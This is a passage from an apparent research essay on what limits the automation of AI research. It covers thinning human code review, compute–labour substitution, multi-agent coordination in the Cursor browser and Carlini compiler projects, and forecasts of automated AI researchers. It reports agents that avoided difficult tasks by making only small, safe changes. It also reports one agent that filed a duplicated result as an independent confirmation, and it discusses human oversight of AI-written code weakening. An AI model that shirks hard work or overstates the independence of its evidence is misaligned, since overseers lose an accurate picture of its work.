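Human reviewers kept up by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, and reviewing them less thoroughly. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker freed from one task does the others more carefully. This company instead used the time that AI saved to produce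 more code, and the remaining human work became more cursory.

Review still caused some delay. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same developer in the same month. But human review did not firmly limit the company's output, because managers could change which code needed review.

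The effect on code quality is harder to determine. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But as He and colleagues point out, this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also well placed to benefit from AI, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code projects created since 2022. In older projects the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, so old code may be a separate bottleneck.

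Human review seems to be getting less thorough at AI organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code projects at 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before on both kinds of pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without commenting.

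These studies cover ordinary software as well as AI research, where mistakes can be harder to notice. Customers complain when a bug breaks a website, but a bug in training code may only make the next model slightly worse, and the lab may never find out. So a lab takes a larger risk than most software companies if it lets human review become less thorough without knowing how good its AI reviewers are.

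### Computing power and research labour

AI can take over a lab's code review, but it can't replace computing power. A software-only intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

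They reasoned that if computing power can easily do the work of people, a lab will buy much more of it per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages. If it can't, the lab will keep the two in nearly the same proportion whatever they cost. They therefore fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make the two inputs easy to exchange.

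The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of such experiments a lab could run, which is research computing divided by the computing used to train its models. The cost of one experiment, measured this way, rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

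In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a software-only explosion is at least possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if better software made further improvements easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are not good enough to show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The labs did not publish how much computing they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The second estimate could therefore be badly wrong, because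 it is hard to learn from such data how labs trade experiments against people.

The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, the threshold that matters for Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, though they describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar. The margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

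Better data would help in choosing between the models, but the choice also depends on how much labs can learn from small experiments. In the earlier example of the deduplication filter, small runs favoured a new recipe that turned out worse at 10,000 times the scale. If such reversals are common, a lab has to test many ideas on large models. Extrapolating well from small runs helps, but in Whitfill and Wu's second model it removes the ceiling only if the extrapolation keeps improving. Agents that made scaling forecasts steadily more accurate would therefore do more to loosen the limit than agents that only proposed more ideas.

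More efficient training would not loosen the compute limit in the same way. A given experiment would take less compute, but the lab could also train a more capable main model with the same chips. If experiments have to scale up with the main model, the lab could run no more of them than before.

### Two restrictions at OpenAI

In July 2026, when OpenAI suddenly shut down the container service it depended on, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

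A description of reinforcement learning by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, helps explain why. One set of machines has the model attempt tasks and adds the attempts to a queue, and another set takes them from the queue and trains the model on them. Many attempts need a container, and without containers those attempts stop, the queue empties, and the training machines sit idle. In the short run, then, σ between containers and chips was close to zero for this kind of work.

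When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost, so substitution seems to have been easy. This case probably differed from that of the container service because researchers could still do the same kind of work with another model, whereas many kinds of training had relied on the container service.

Other factors confound both events. OpenAI's two-week training pause accounts for part of the fall after the shutdown. Most of the computing Astra used between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security measures, so its ordinary research had already shrunk before the August restriction.

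The August figure also measures where the chips went, not what researchers learned from using them. OpenAI's researchers may have found almost equally valuable work for the chips, or they may have run experiments they would otherwise have considered a waste of time. OpenAI said in an August statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, that it was continuing smaller-scale training and evaluation while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Whether that was a good substitute depends on how much researchers can learn about large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's two models also differ on this point.

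### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks

People who expect rapid acceleration can reasonably reply that a bottleneck attracts effort, because fixing it is worth more than improving anything else. Within months of setting its target, the software company in He and colleagues' study had AI systems reviewing more of its code than people did, and Anthropic built its own AI reviewer. A lab can also redesign a slow stage or skip it, for instance by dropping a trial run once its forecasts are good enough. AI researchers can work on whatever is slowest, including the tools that would automate it. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become an organization's most important skill.

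*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about the whole economy, concludes that it is hard to construct a scenario with full automation and no explosive growth, because once AI does every task, no human task remains as a bottleneck. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Tom Davidson and others can produce runaway growth even while some bottlenecks remain, if automation advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues note that this model includes automated research on hardware as well as software. It therefore gives less support to the possibility of runaway growth with fixed hardware.

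The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) are more cautious. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they treat tasks as weak links, parts whose low output holds back the whole. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output limited by the others. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated in 1950 but no further tasks had been automated.

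In a lab, this would mean that agents already good at writing code add little by getting better at it. The large gains come when they take over tasks that people still do. This supports both those who want to direct AI at the slowest stage and those who doubt that success at coding will be enough.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. In their model, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of such a link. Computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

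Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary, and part of the history comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in each year, a measurement they call heroic. Critics also dispute the speed of automation. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

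Forecasts for the whole economy don't transfer directly to a lab, because most of a lab's tasks happen on computers, while farms, hospitals and building sites involve a lot of physical work that machines may take decades to learn. A lab could plausibly automate all its tasks long before the economy does. Even with no human tasks left, computing power would remain a bottleneck, because in a software-only explosion it is the one input that AI researchers cannot increase.

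Redesigning an organization around a new technology can also take a long time. Mechanical telephone switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s. Operators once made up more than half of the company's workforce, and almost everything else it did had developed around them. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that automation began only after AT&T had adapted the company and the technology to each other, and that it then took decades more. A lab can change its software much faster than AT&T could replace its exchanges. But even when agents can do a job, the lab may still have to change several other jobs before it can use them.

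### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from records of how long each change spends at each stage of a lab's research. For example, the wait for review might fall from a week to a day, leaving the queue for large experiments as the longest wait. If the total time from idea to model keeps falling as the bottleneck moves, the lab is removing bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. But if the total stops falling even though agents keep getting better at coding, the remaining slow stages are limiting the pace of research.

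To measure σ, a lab could randomly give some teams more agent labour and others more computing power for experiments. The changes would have to be large. In the table above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and nobody measures research output accurately enough to tell those apart. Ten times as much labour would raise output by about 80% if σ is 0.5 and more than quadruple it if σ is 2. The teams would also have to work on problems whose results matter for large models, because a test that used only small models would assume an answer to the question in dispute.

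Labs could use their existing records to list the changes that helped in small experiments and count how many still helped at ten, a hundred and a thousand times the scale. If the share that still helps stays the same across model generations while the small experiments stay the same size, computing power is less of a limit than Whitfill and Wu's second model implies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much each bottleneck slows progress. They also say that better estimates of the returns to research effort need data on how companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers.

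For code review, a lab could randomly send some changes to human reviewers and others only to AI reviewers, then count the bugs that surface over the following year. It could also plant known bugs in a separate copy of its training code, since ordinary use might never reveal bugs that only make a model slightly worse.

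## Organizing research done by many AI agents

A lab can assign more agents to a slow stage of its research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, predicts that each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. How much such a workforce achieves will depend partly on how the lab divides the work and combines the results.

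### Why adding workers can slow a project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers now call this Brooks's law. The newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with.

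The time workers spend keeping up with each other can grow very quickly. If any two workers may need to talk, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Suppose, for illustration, that coordinating each pair takes 2% of one worker's time. A team of 50 would then get as much done as 25.5 people working without interruption, which is the most a team of any size could do, and a team of 100 would get as much done as one person.

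Real organizations avoid this because most of their members never talk to one another. If each manager handles ten people, a thousand workers need 100 managers, who need ten managers, who need one. That makes 111 managers and only 1,110 links, since everyone except the person at the top reports to one manager.

The drawback is that news passes through more people. If each link preserves 80% of what matters, the person at the top, three links up, receives about half of what a worker knew. Two workers in distant branches are six links apart, so only about a quarter gets through. A hierarchy works well when distant branches rarely need each other's details, but in a lab they sometimes do, as when two teams separately write filters that delete many of the same documents.

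### Costs that copies of a model avoid

Copies of a model avoid several of these problems. A lab doesn't have to recruit them, and the thousandth copy starts with everything the first one learned in training. They have no careers to protect, which removes one reason to hide a failed experiment or defend a pet project. They can also read a report in seconds, while people would spend an hour discussing it. The 2% in the example could be far lower for agents.

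A new copy of a model has no information about what has happened on the project since the model was trained. It has to get this from the code and notes, but its context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so it cannot hold everything that a thousand other agents have written.

Other difficulties come from the work itself. Extra agents can't analyse a training run before it finishes. Agents that change the same code need an up-to-date version of it, and someone has to catch errors before others build on them. Someone also has to share out the chips and decide when a line of work is finished or hopeless.

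A shared record can be hard to keep useful, as an episode in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) shows. Four agents were improving the same software, and each could read a common log of attempts and notes. One agent checked the log when it began a session. While it worked, another agent thought of the same next step and submitted it. Two minutes later, the first agent submitted its own version without checking the log again and got an identical score. In another case, an agent announced its next step beforehand, but the announcement could help only if the other agent reread the right note.

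Both agents noticed the duplication afterwards, and one filed its result as an independent confirmation. This added little evidence, because two copies that start from the same program and have the same idea are not very independent. Duplication like this is harmless when a test takes minutes, but it would have wasted a lot of compute if both agents had booked a large part of the cluster.

### When groups do better than single agents

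The broadest comparison so far is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, giving groups and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They organized the groups in four ways. In the simplest, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both.

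The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of group. A rise from 30% to 60% would count as +100%.

| Type of task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
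| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results differed by task. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide well. To build a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A group with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see it.

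Groups of agents did much better when they checked one another's work. Agents that worked separately succeeded on 37.0% of tasks overall, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The rate was 46.3% with a coordinator and 47.7% with debate. So a group needed some way of catching errors just to match a single agent, and it took nearly four times as many steps to do so.

Kim and colleagues also found that using a group of agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, teamwork will become less useful as models improve. They call this finding their most robust, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. When they allowed for having only six benchmarks, their analysis still clearly showed that groups do better on tasks that single agents do well on, which is to be expected. It no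 longer clearly showed that extra agents help less on those tasks. The 45% rule did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, so it may still prove useful.

Comparing at equal budgets is the right way to find out whether a group of agents uses computing power well, but a lab may care more about what it gains by spending extra. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to look into different parts of the question. This system beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent.

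Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On another test of web searching, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A group of agents can still be useful because a single agent may be unable to use the extra tokens. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while a group succeeded by splitting up the list.

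Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent delegated poorly. They created 50 agents for simple questions, or kept searching when they already had enough information. When agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Engineers fixed much of this by adding rules to the instructions, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. These rules are a kind of organizational know-how that people developed by watching the agents fail.

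### How groups of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known study of these failures in 2025. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they analysed more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. Some failures come from the design, for instance ambiguous instructions or overlapping roles. Others arise between agents, when messages don't reach the right agent or the agents have different ideas of the current state of the work. The rest come from poor checking of the results.

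Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the organization is badly structured. Their conclusion is plausible for some of the 14, since even a very capable agent can't know that another agent has changed a file if nothing prompts it to check. But a better model may notice that its instructions are ambiguous and ask for clarification, and the models in this study are now old.

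The categories also give little guidance on which repair would help most. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, lets a single failure have several labels because the causes often interact. For example, a vague assignment may lead two agents to make incompatible changes that a weak test fails to catch, and fixing any one of these three problems might have saved the project.

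### Larger groups and separate teams

Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents, far fewer than a lab would run. In a newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell until groups reached about eight agents, then rose. They consider about eight agents the most efficient group size.

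But tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. Every project uses some tokens on work that doesn't grow with the team, such as writing the plan, and dividing these among more agents lowers the average even if the extra agents achieve nothing. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. Wu and colleagues also tried an arrangement that Brooks recommended for programmers, modelled on a surgical team, in which specialists work around one coordinator. It matched other arrangements on quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer.

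A lab with a hundred agents could have them all work alone and keep the best answer, put them all in one team, or split them into several separate teams and keep the best team's answer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several teams did better than either alternative, and that their advantage over agents working alone grew with the number of agents.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred agents working alone score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best agent will score about 62.5. If teams of ten average 58 with the same spread, the best of ten teams will score about 65.7. A single team of a hundred might average 62, but the lab would have no other teams to choose from.

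The study had few runs with teams of more than ten, so the best team size remains unclear. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which team did best. If the teams are choosing a research direction, picking the most convincing of ten reports may just select the best-written one.

Early results are discouraging for the idea of mixing different models to avoid the blind spots that copies share. In a small test of 13 mixed groups, Kim and colleagues found that those with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups of equals did two points better, mostly because of their stronger members. The test used only a web-searching benchmark, which may not reward different ways of thinking as much as research does.

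Agents that work on the same code at the same time can do much worse than a single agent. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared one agent that did a whole job with parallel agents that each knew only their own part. With open-weight models, the single agent succeeded 96% of the time and the parallel agents 32%, although both could run the tests that decided success. The agents with separate parts did much better when they took turns, each handing the changed code to the next, at about the same cost.

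If agents take turns changing a codebase, they lose the speed that made using a group attractive, and a thousand agents can't all wait their turn. They need tasks they can do without knowing what the others are doing. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, are building tests for situations where agents aren't told about one another's changes. They point out that this can also happen temporarily in a group that normally communicates.

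When work can be split into independent parts, a group of agents can be both faster and better than a single agent. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents had to work out by trial and error how a robot could make toast. A single agent scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours. Four agents, each with its own copy of the environment and all sharing their notes, scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, with a smaller total budget of attempts. With a different model, using two agents saved time but did not improve the score. This was one task, but it resembles the many small experiments at a lab in which each attempt teaches something and none has to wait for another.

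### A browser and a compiler

Two companies have tried parallel agents on much larger software projects. Cursor, which makes coding tools, began with agents of equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file so that no other agent could change it, and claimed a task. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because most were waiting.

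After Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler system, the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes, so none of them took responsibility for the hard parts. People in a company might do this to protect their careers. These agents had no careers to protect, so removing self-interest from an organization does not remove every problem that self-interest can cause.

Cursor's next arrangement had three roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas of it. Workers each completed a task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With hundreds of workers, the system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor had also tried an agent that combined the workers' changes and checked their quality, but removed it because it became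 a bottleneck. The workers could resolve most conflicts themselves.

This hierarchy evidently suited the work better than treating the agents as equals, but Cursor did not run a controlled comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company also credited newer models that stay coherent for longer. Lin says that the instructions mattered more than the model or the surrounding software. He provides the browser's source code and a screenshot, but does not report how many web pages it displays correctly.

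In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, without any managers, to write a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions a machine can run. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

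Carlini's agents also used locks. To claim a task, an agent added a file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, the system that stored the code made the second one choose again. Cursor's agents had all waited for one file, whereas Carlini's had to wait only if they wanted the same task. Carlini's agents also had plenty of tasks, because each could pick a different test that the compiler was failing. These differences may explain why agents with equal status did better for Carlini, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

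The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because this was one enormous task, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that he could trust. He compiled most of the files with GCC and a random few with the new compiler. If Linux worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. Otherwise, the fault was in those files, and the agent could narrow the search by giving more of them back to GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Later, the agents had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

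No agent thought of this, and Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter automatic checks, but the breakages continued. He thinks the compiler nearly reached the limit of what that model could do. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026) reports Lattner's view that AI is automating the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important.

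### Why a compiler divides more easily than research

Carlini's agents started with a precise goal and thousands of tests that other people had written over many years. When these were not enough, the agents could use GCC to check whether almost any piece of code should work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) studied agents that built whole programs and could compare them against an existing one. Their scores correlated more strongly with how much they checked against that program than with the number of agents. This doesn't show that checking raised the scores, since the most capable runs may also check more, but it fits Carlini's experience.

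Translating code is even easier, because the old program defines what the new one has to do. Cursor's agents moved the company's own product from one software framework to another in just over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful human review when Lin described it.

The tests also make the tasks fairly independent. If one agent fixes how the compiler handles division, the other bugs still need fixing. But in research, a result can change what everybody should do next. If one agent discovers that an evaluation contains leaked answers, ten others may have to abandon comparisons they made with it. The lab could not have avoided this by dividing the work better at the start, because nobody knew about the leak.

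A lab can borrow some of Carlini's method by using its last successful training recipe as the reference, as he used GCC, and putting one new change into it at a time to find which one does harm. A compiled program usually works or fails within minutes, and an agent can find a single faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds by repeatedly halving the set of possible files. But ten large training runs could use most of a year's computing, and each might end with a difference in loss too small to interpret. Pairs of changes that are harmful only together are even harder to find.

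Deciding when to stop is also easier when building a compiler than in research, because the share of tests the compiler passes shows roughly how much work is left. Lin says Cursor's agents occasionally ran far too long, while the Princeton team's research agents stopped too early.

Some research can be split among many agents, as the compiler was. Agents can test hundreds of settings on small models, or work on a problem where progress is clearly scored, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision. A large group of agents should greatly speed up this part of a lab's work, but it will help less with the few decisions that depend on everything the lab has learned.

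### Firms made of copies

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks comparisons with human organizations miss what is most important about AI workers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs as capable as people. It could copy its best engineer a million times, including that engineer's judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

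In his boldest claim, Patel imagines a central AI at Google, named after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that sends out specialized copies of itself and merges what each one learns back into itself. They could exchange written summaries, pass internal representations directly to one another, or have the company change the model's weights. In this scenario, there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and no employees would put their own interests before the firm's. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

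The experiments support the claim about copying, at least for work that can be divided. Hundreds of agents worked on one browser, and Carlini spent $20,000 on the compiler, which he said was a fraction of what it would have cost him to produce it himself. Once Cursor had found an arrangement of planners and workers that worked, it could reuse it at no cost. Human organizations have found it difficult to reproduce successful arrangements, as the attempts to repeat Xerox PARC showed.

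Merging has much less support so far. The agents in these experiments share what they learn through written notes, and the two that made the same change two minutes apart had access to the same notes. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a more careful system, in which parallel workers test different hypotheses and share their conclusions at the end of each cycle. Those conclusions are still summaries, so they leave things out, as a manager's report does. These results can't refute Patel's essay, which concerns much more capable systems, but they do show that agents don't share knowledge freely just because they are digital.

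A central AI would also have a lot to read. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens a day each, a thousand AI researchers would write 500 million tokens a day. If the central AI couldn't read all of this, it would have to rely on summaries, or on many copies of itself that each read a part and coordinate with one another. This would again be a hierarchy, but it could have far fewer levels than a human one, since an AI manager could probably supervise many more than ten workers.

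Training the model on the lab's own records would avoid some of this. New copies would then start out knowing the project, which note-taking can't fully achieve. But whenever the lab learned something important, it would have to retrain the model and check that the new version hadn't become worse at something else.

It is also unclear whether a lab should want all its agents to know the same things. Separate teams beat one large team partly because they reached different results and the lab could keep the best. If every agent immediately absorbed every other agent's conclusions, the lab would in effect have one team and one result. *The Agentic Scientist* describes a system that can periodically erase its workers' notes, keeping only the best program, so that old conclusions don't bias new work.

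Patel himself says that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against something outside the firm, which in a market is profit and loss. Carlini's agents could check their work against GCC every few minutes. A lab's nearest equivalents are its large training runs and its customers' response, and it gets few of either in a year. Between those tests, a mistaken conclusion would spread through a merged workforce as fast as a correct one.

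## Automating a researcher's job and automating the whole lab

Patel's imagined firm has AI systems in every job from the start. Forecasts of how AI research will speed up usually begin earlier, with a system that matches or exceeds a person in one job, such as coder or researcher. These milestones are convenient because a lab can compare the system with its own employees. Automating the whole lab would be a much larger change. AI systems and their tools would carry out every function needed to produce a better model, without human staff.

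### Coders and researchers

The best-known role milestones come from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines a superhuman coder by what the company could do with 5% of its computing power. With that share, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and the agents must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. They must also cover the specialities of its other top coders. Coding includes implementing an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same standards for the best researcher's whole job.

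For a lab with 4,000 researchers, either milestone means 120,000 agents. The lab could check their speed and quality by giving them tasks one at a time, but this would not show whether 120,000 of them could share a cluster and agree on one training recipe.

The AI Futures Project has since dropped its scenario's requirement for 30-fold speed and numbers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces an automated coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. Working alone on 5% of the project's computing power, it has to be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. The superhuman AI researcher is now a system that makes "all human researchers obsolete". But to qualify in the model, a system only has to be an automated coder and have research taste equal to that of a staff made up entirely of people as good as the best researcher. The model leaves out anything researchers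 do for a lab, such as noticing that an evaluation has become misleading, unless it counts as coding or taste.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AI milestones by what a company would prefer. An automated coder exists once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

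This test is more demanding than the two abilities in the model, because the AI would also have to replace whatever else the researchers had been doing. The test compares having only AI researchers with having only human ones, so a company might prefer the AI researchers and still do much better with both. The result also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI uses the word for people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so firing its researchers would remove much of the lab. A company with a narrower definition could fire its researchers and keep the engineers and managers the AI researchers would depend on.

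### Forecast dates

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that the automated coder would arrive by late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved that date to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. Extrapolations from company revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they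 acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all think one will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

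That is a large revision to base on one very uncertain measurement. But METR measured the progress of an entire lab, so its estimate already reflects Anthropic's organizational delays. It is harder to say whether the acceleration will continue until the researchers are unnecessary, because the functions people still perform may be the slowest to automate.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have AI with the research ability of an intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a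 few days. The announcement does not give a required success rate.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He may well be right about the tasks, but interns also learn how a lab works, and some later join it. A lab that stops taking interns gets the same tasks done but loses some of its future senior researchers, an effect that is not included in any definition of the role.

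OpenAI's goal for 2028 is less precise. The company describes an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes this to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Pachocki has also spoken of "a whole research lab in a data center" in an MIT Technology Review interview (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). OpenAI could build a supervised researcher by March 2028 without being close to automating a whole lab.

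OpenAI's ambitions seemed to narrow in mid-2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts the company's earlier goal of a fully autonomous research system with a post by Pachocki and Sam Altman, the chief executive. They thought that by March 2028 AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing.

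The Decoder points out that the reasons for the change could be technical or social, which matters for forecasting. If OpenAI's leaders doubt that AI will be able to do the rest of the research, their statement is evidence about what AI can do. If they could automate the rest but prefer not to, a competitor might choose differently. Their sentence about March 2028 reads like a forecast, but most of the argument around it is about what people should want. In September Pachocki wrote that the core challenge is not "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people involved, which suggests that choice is a large part of the reason for the change.

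### Definitions that cover an organization

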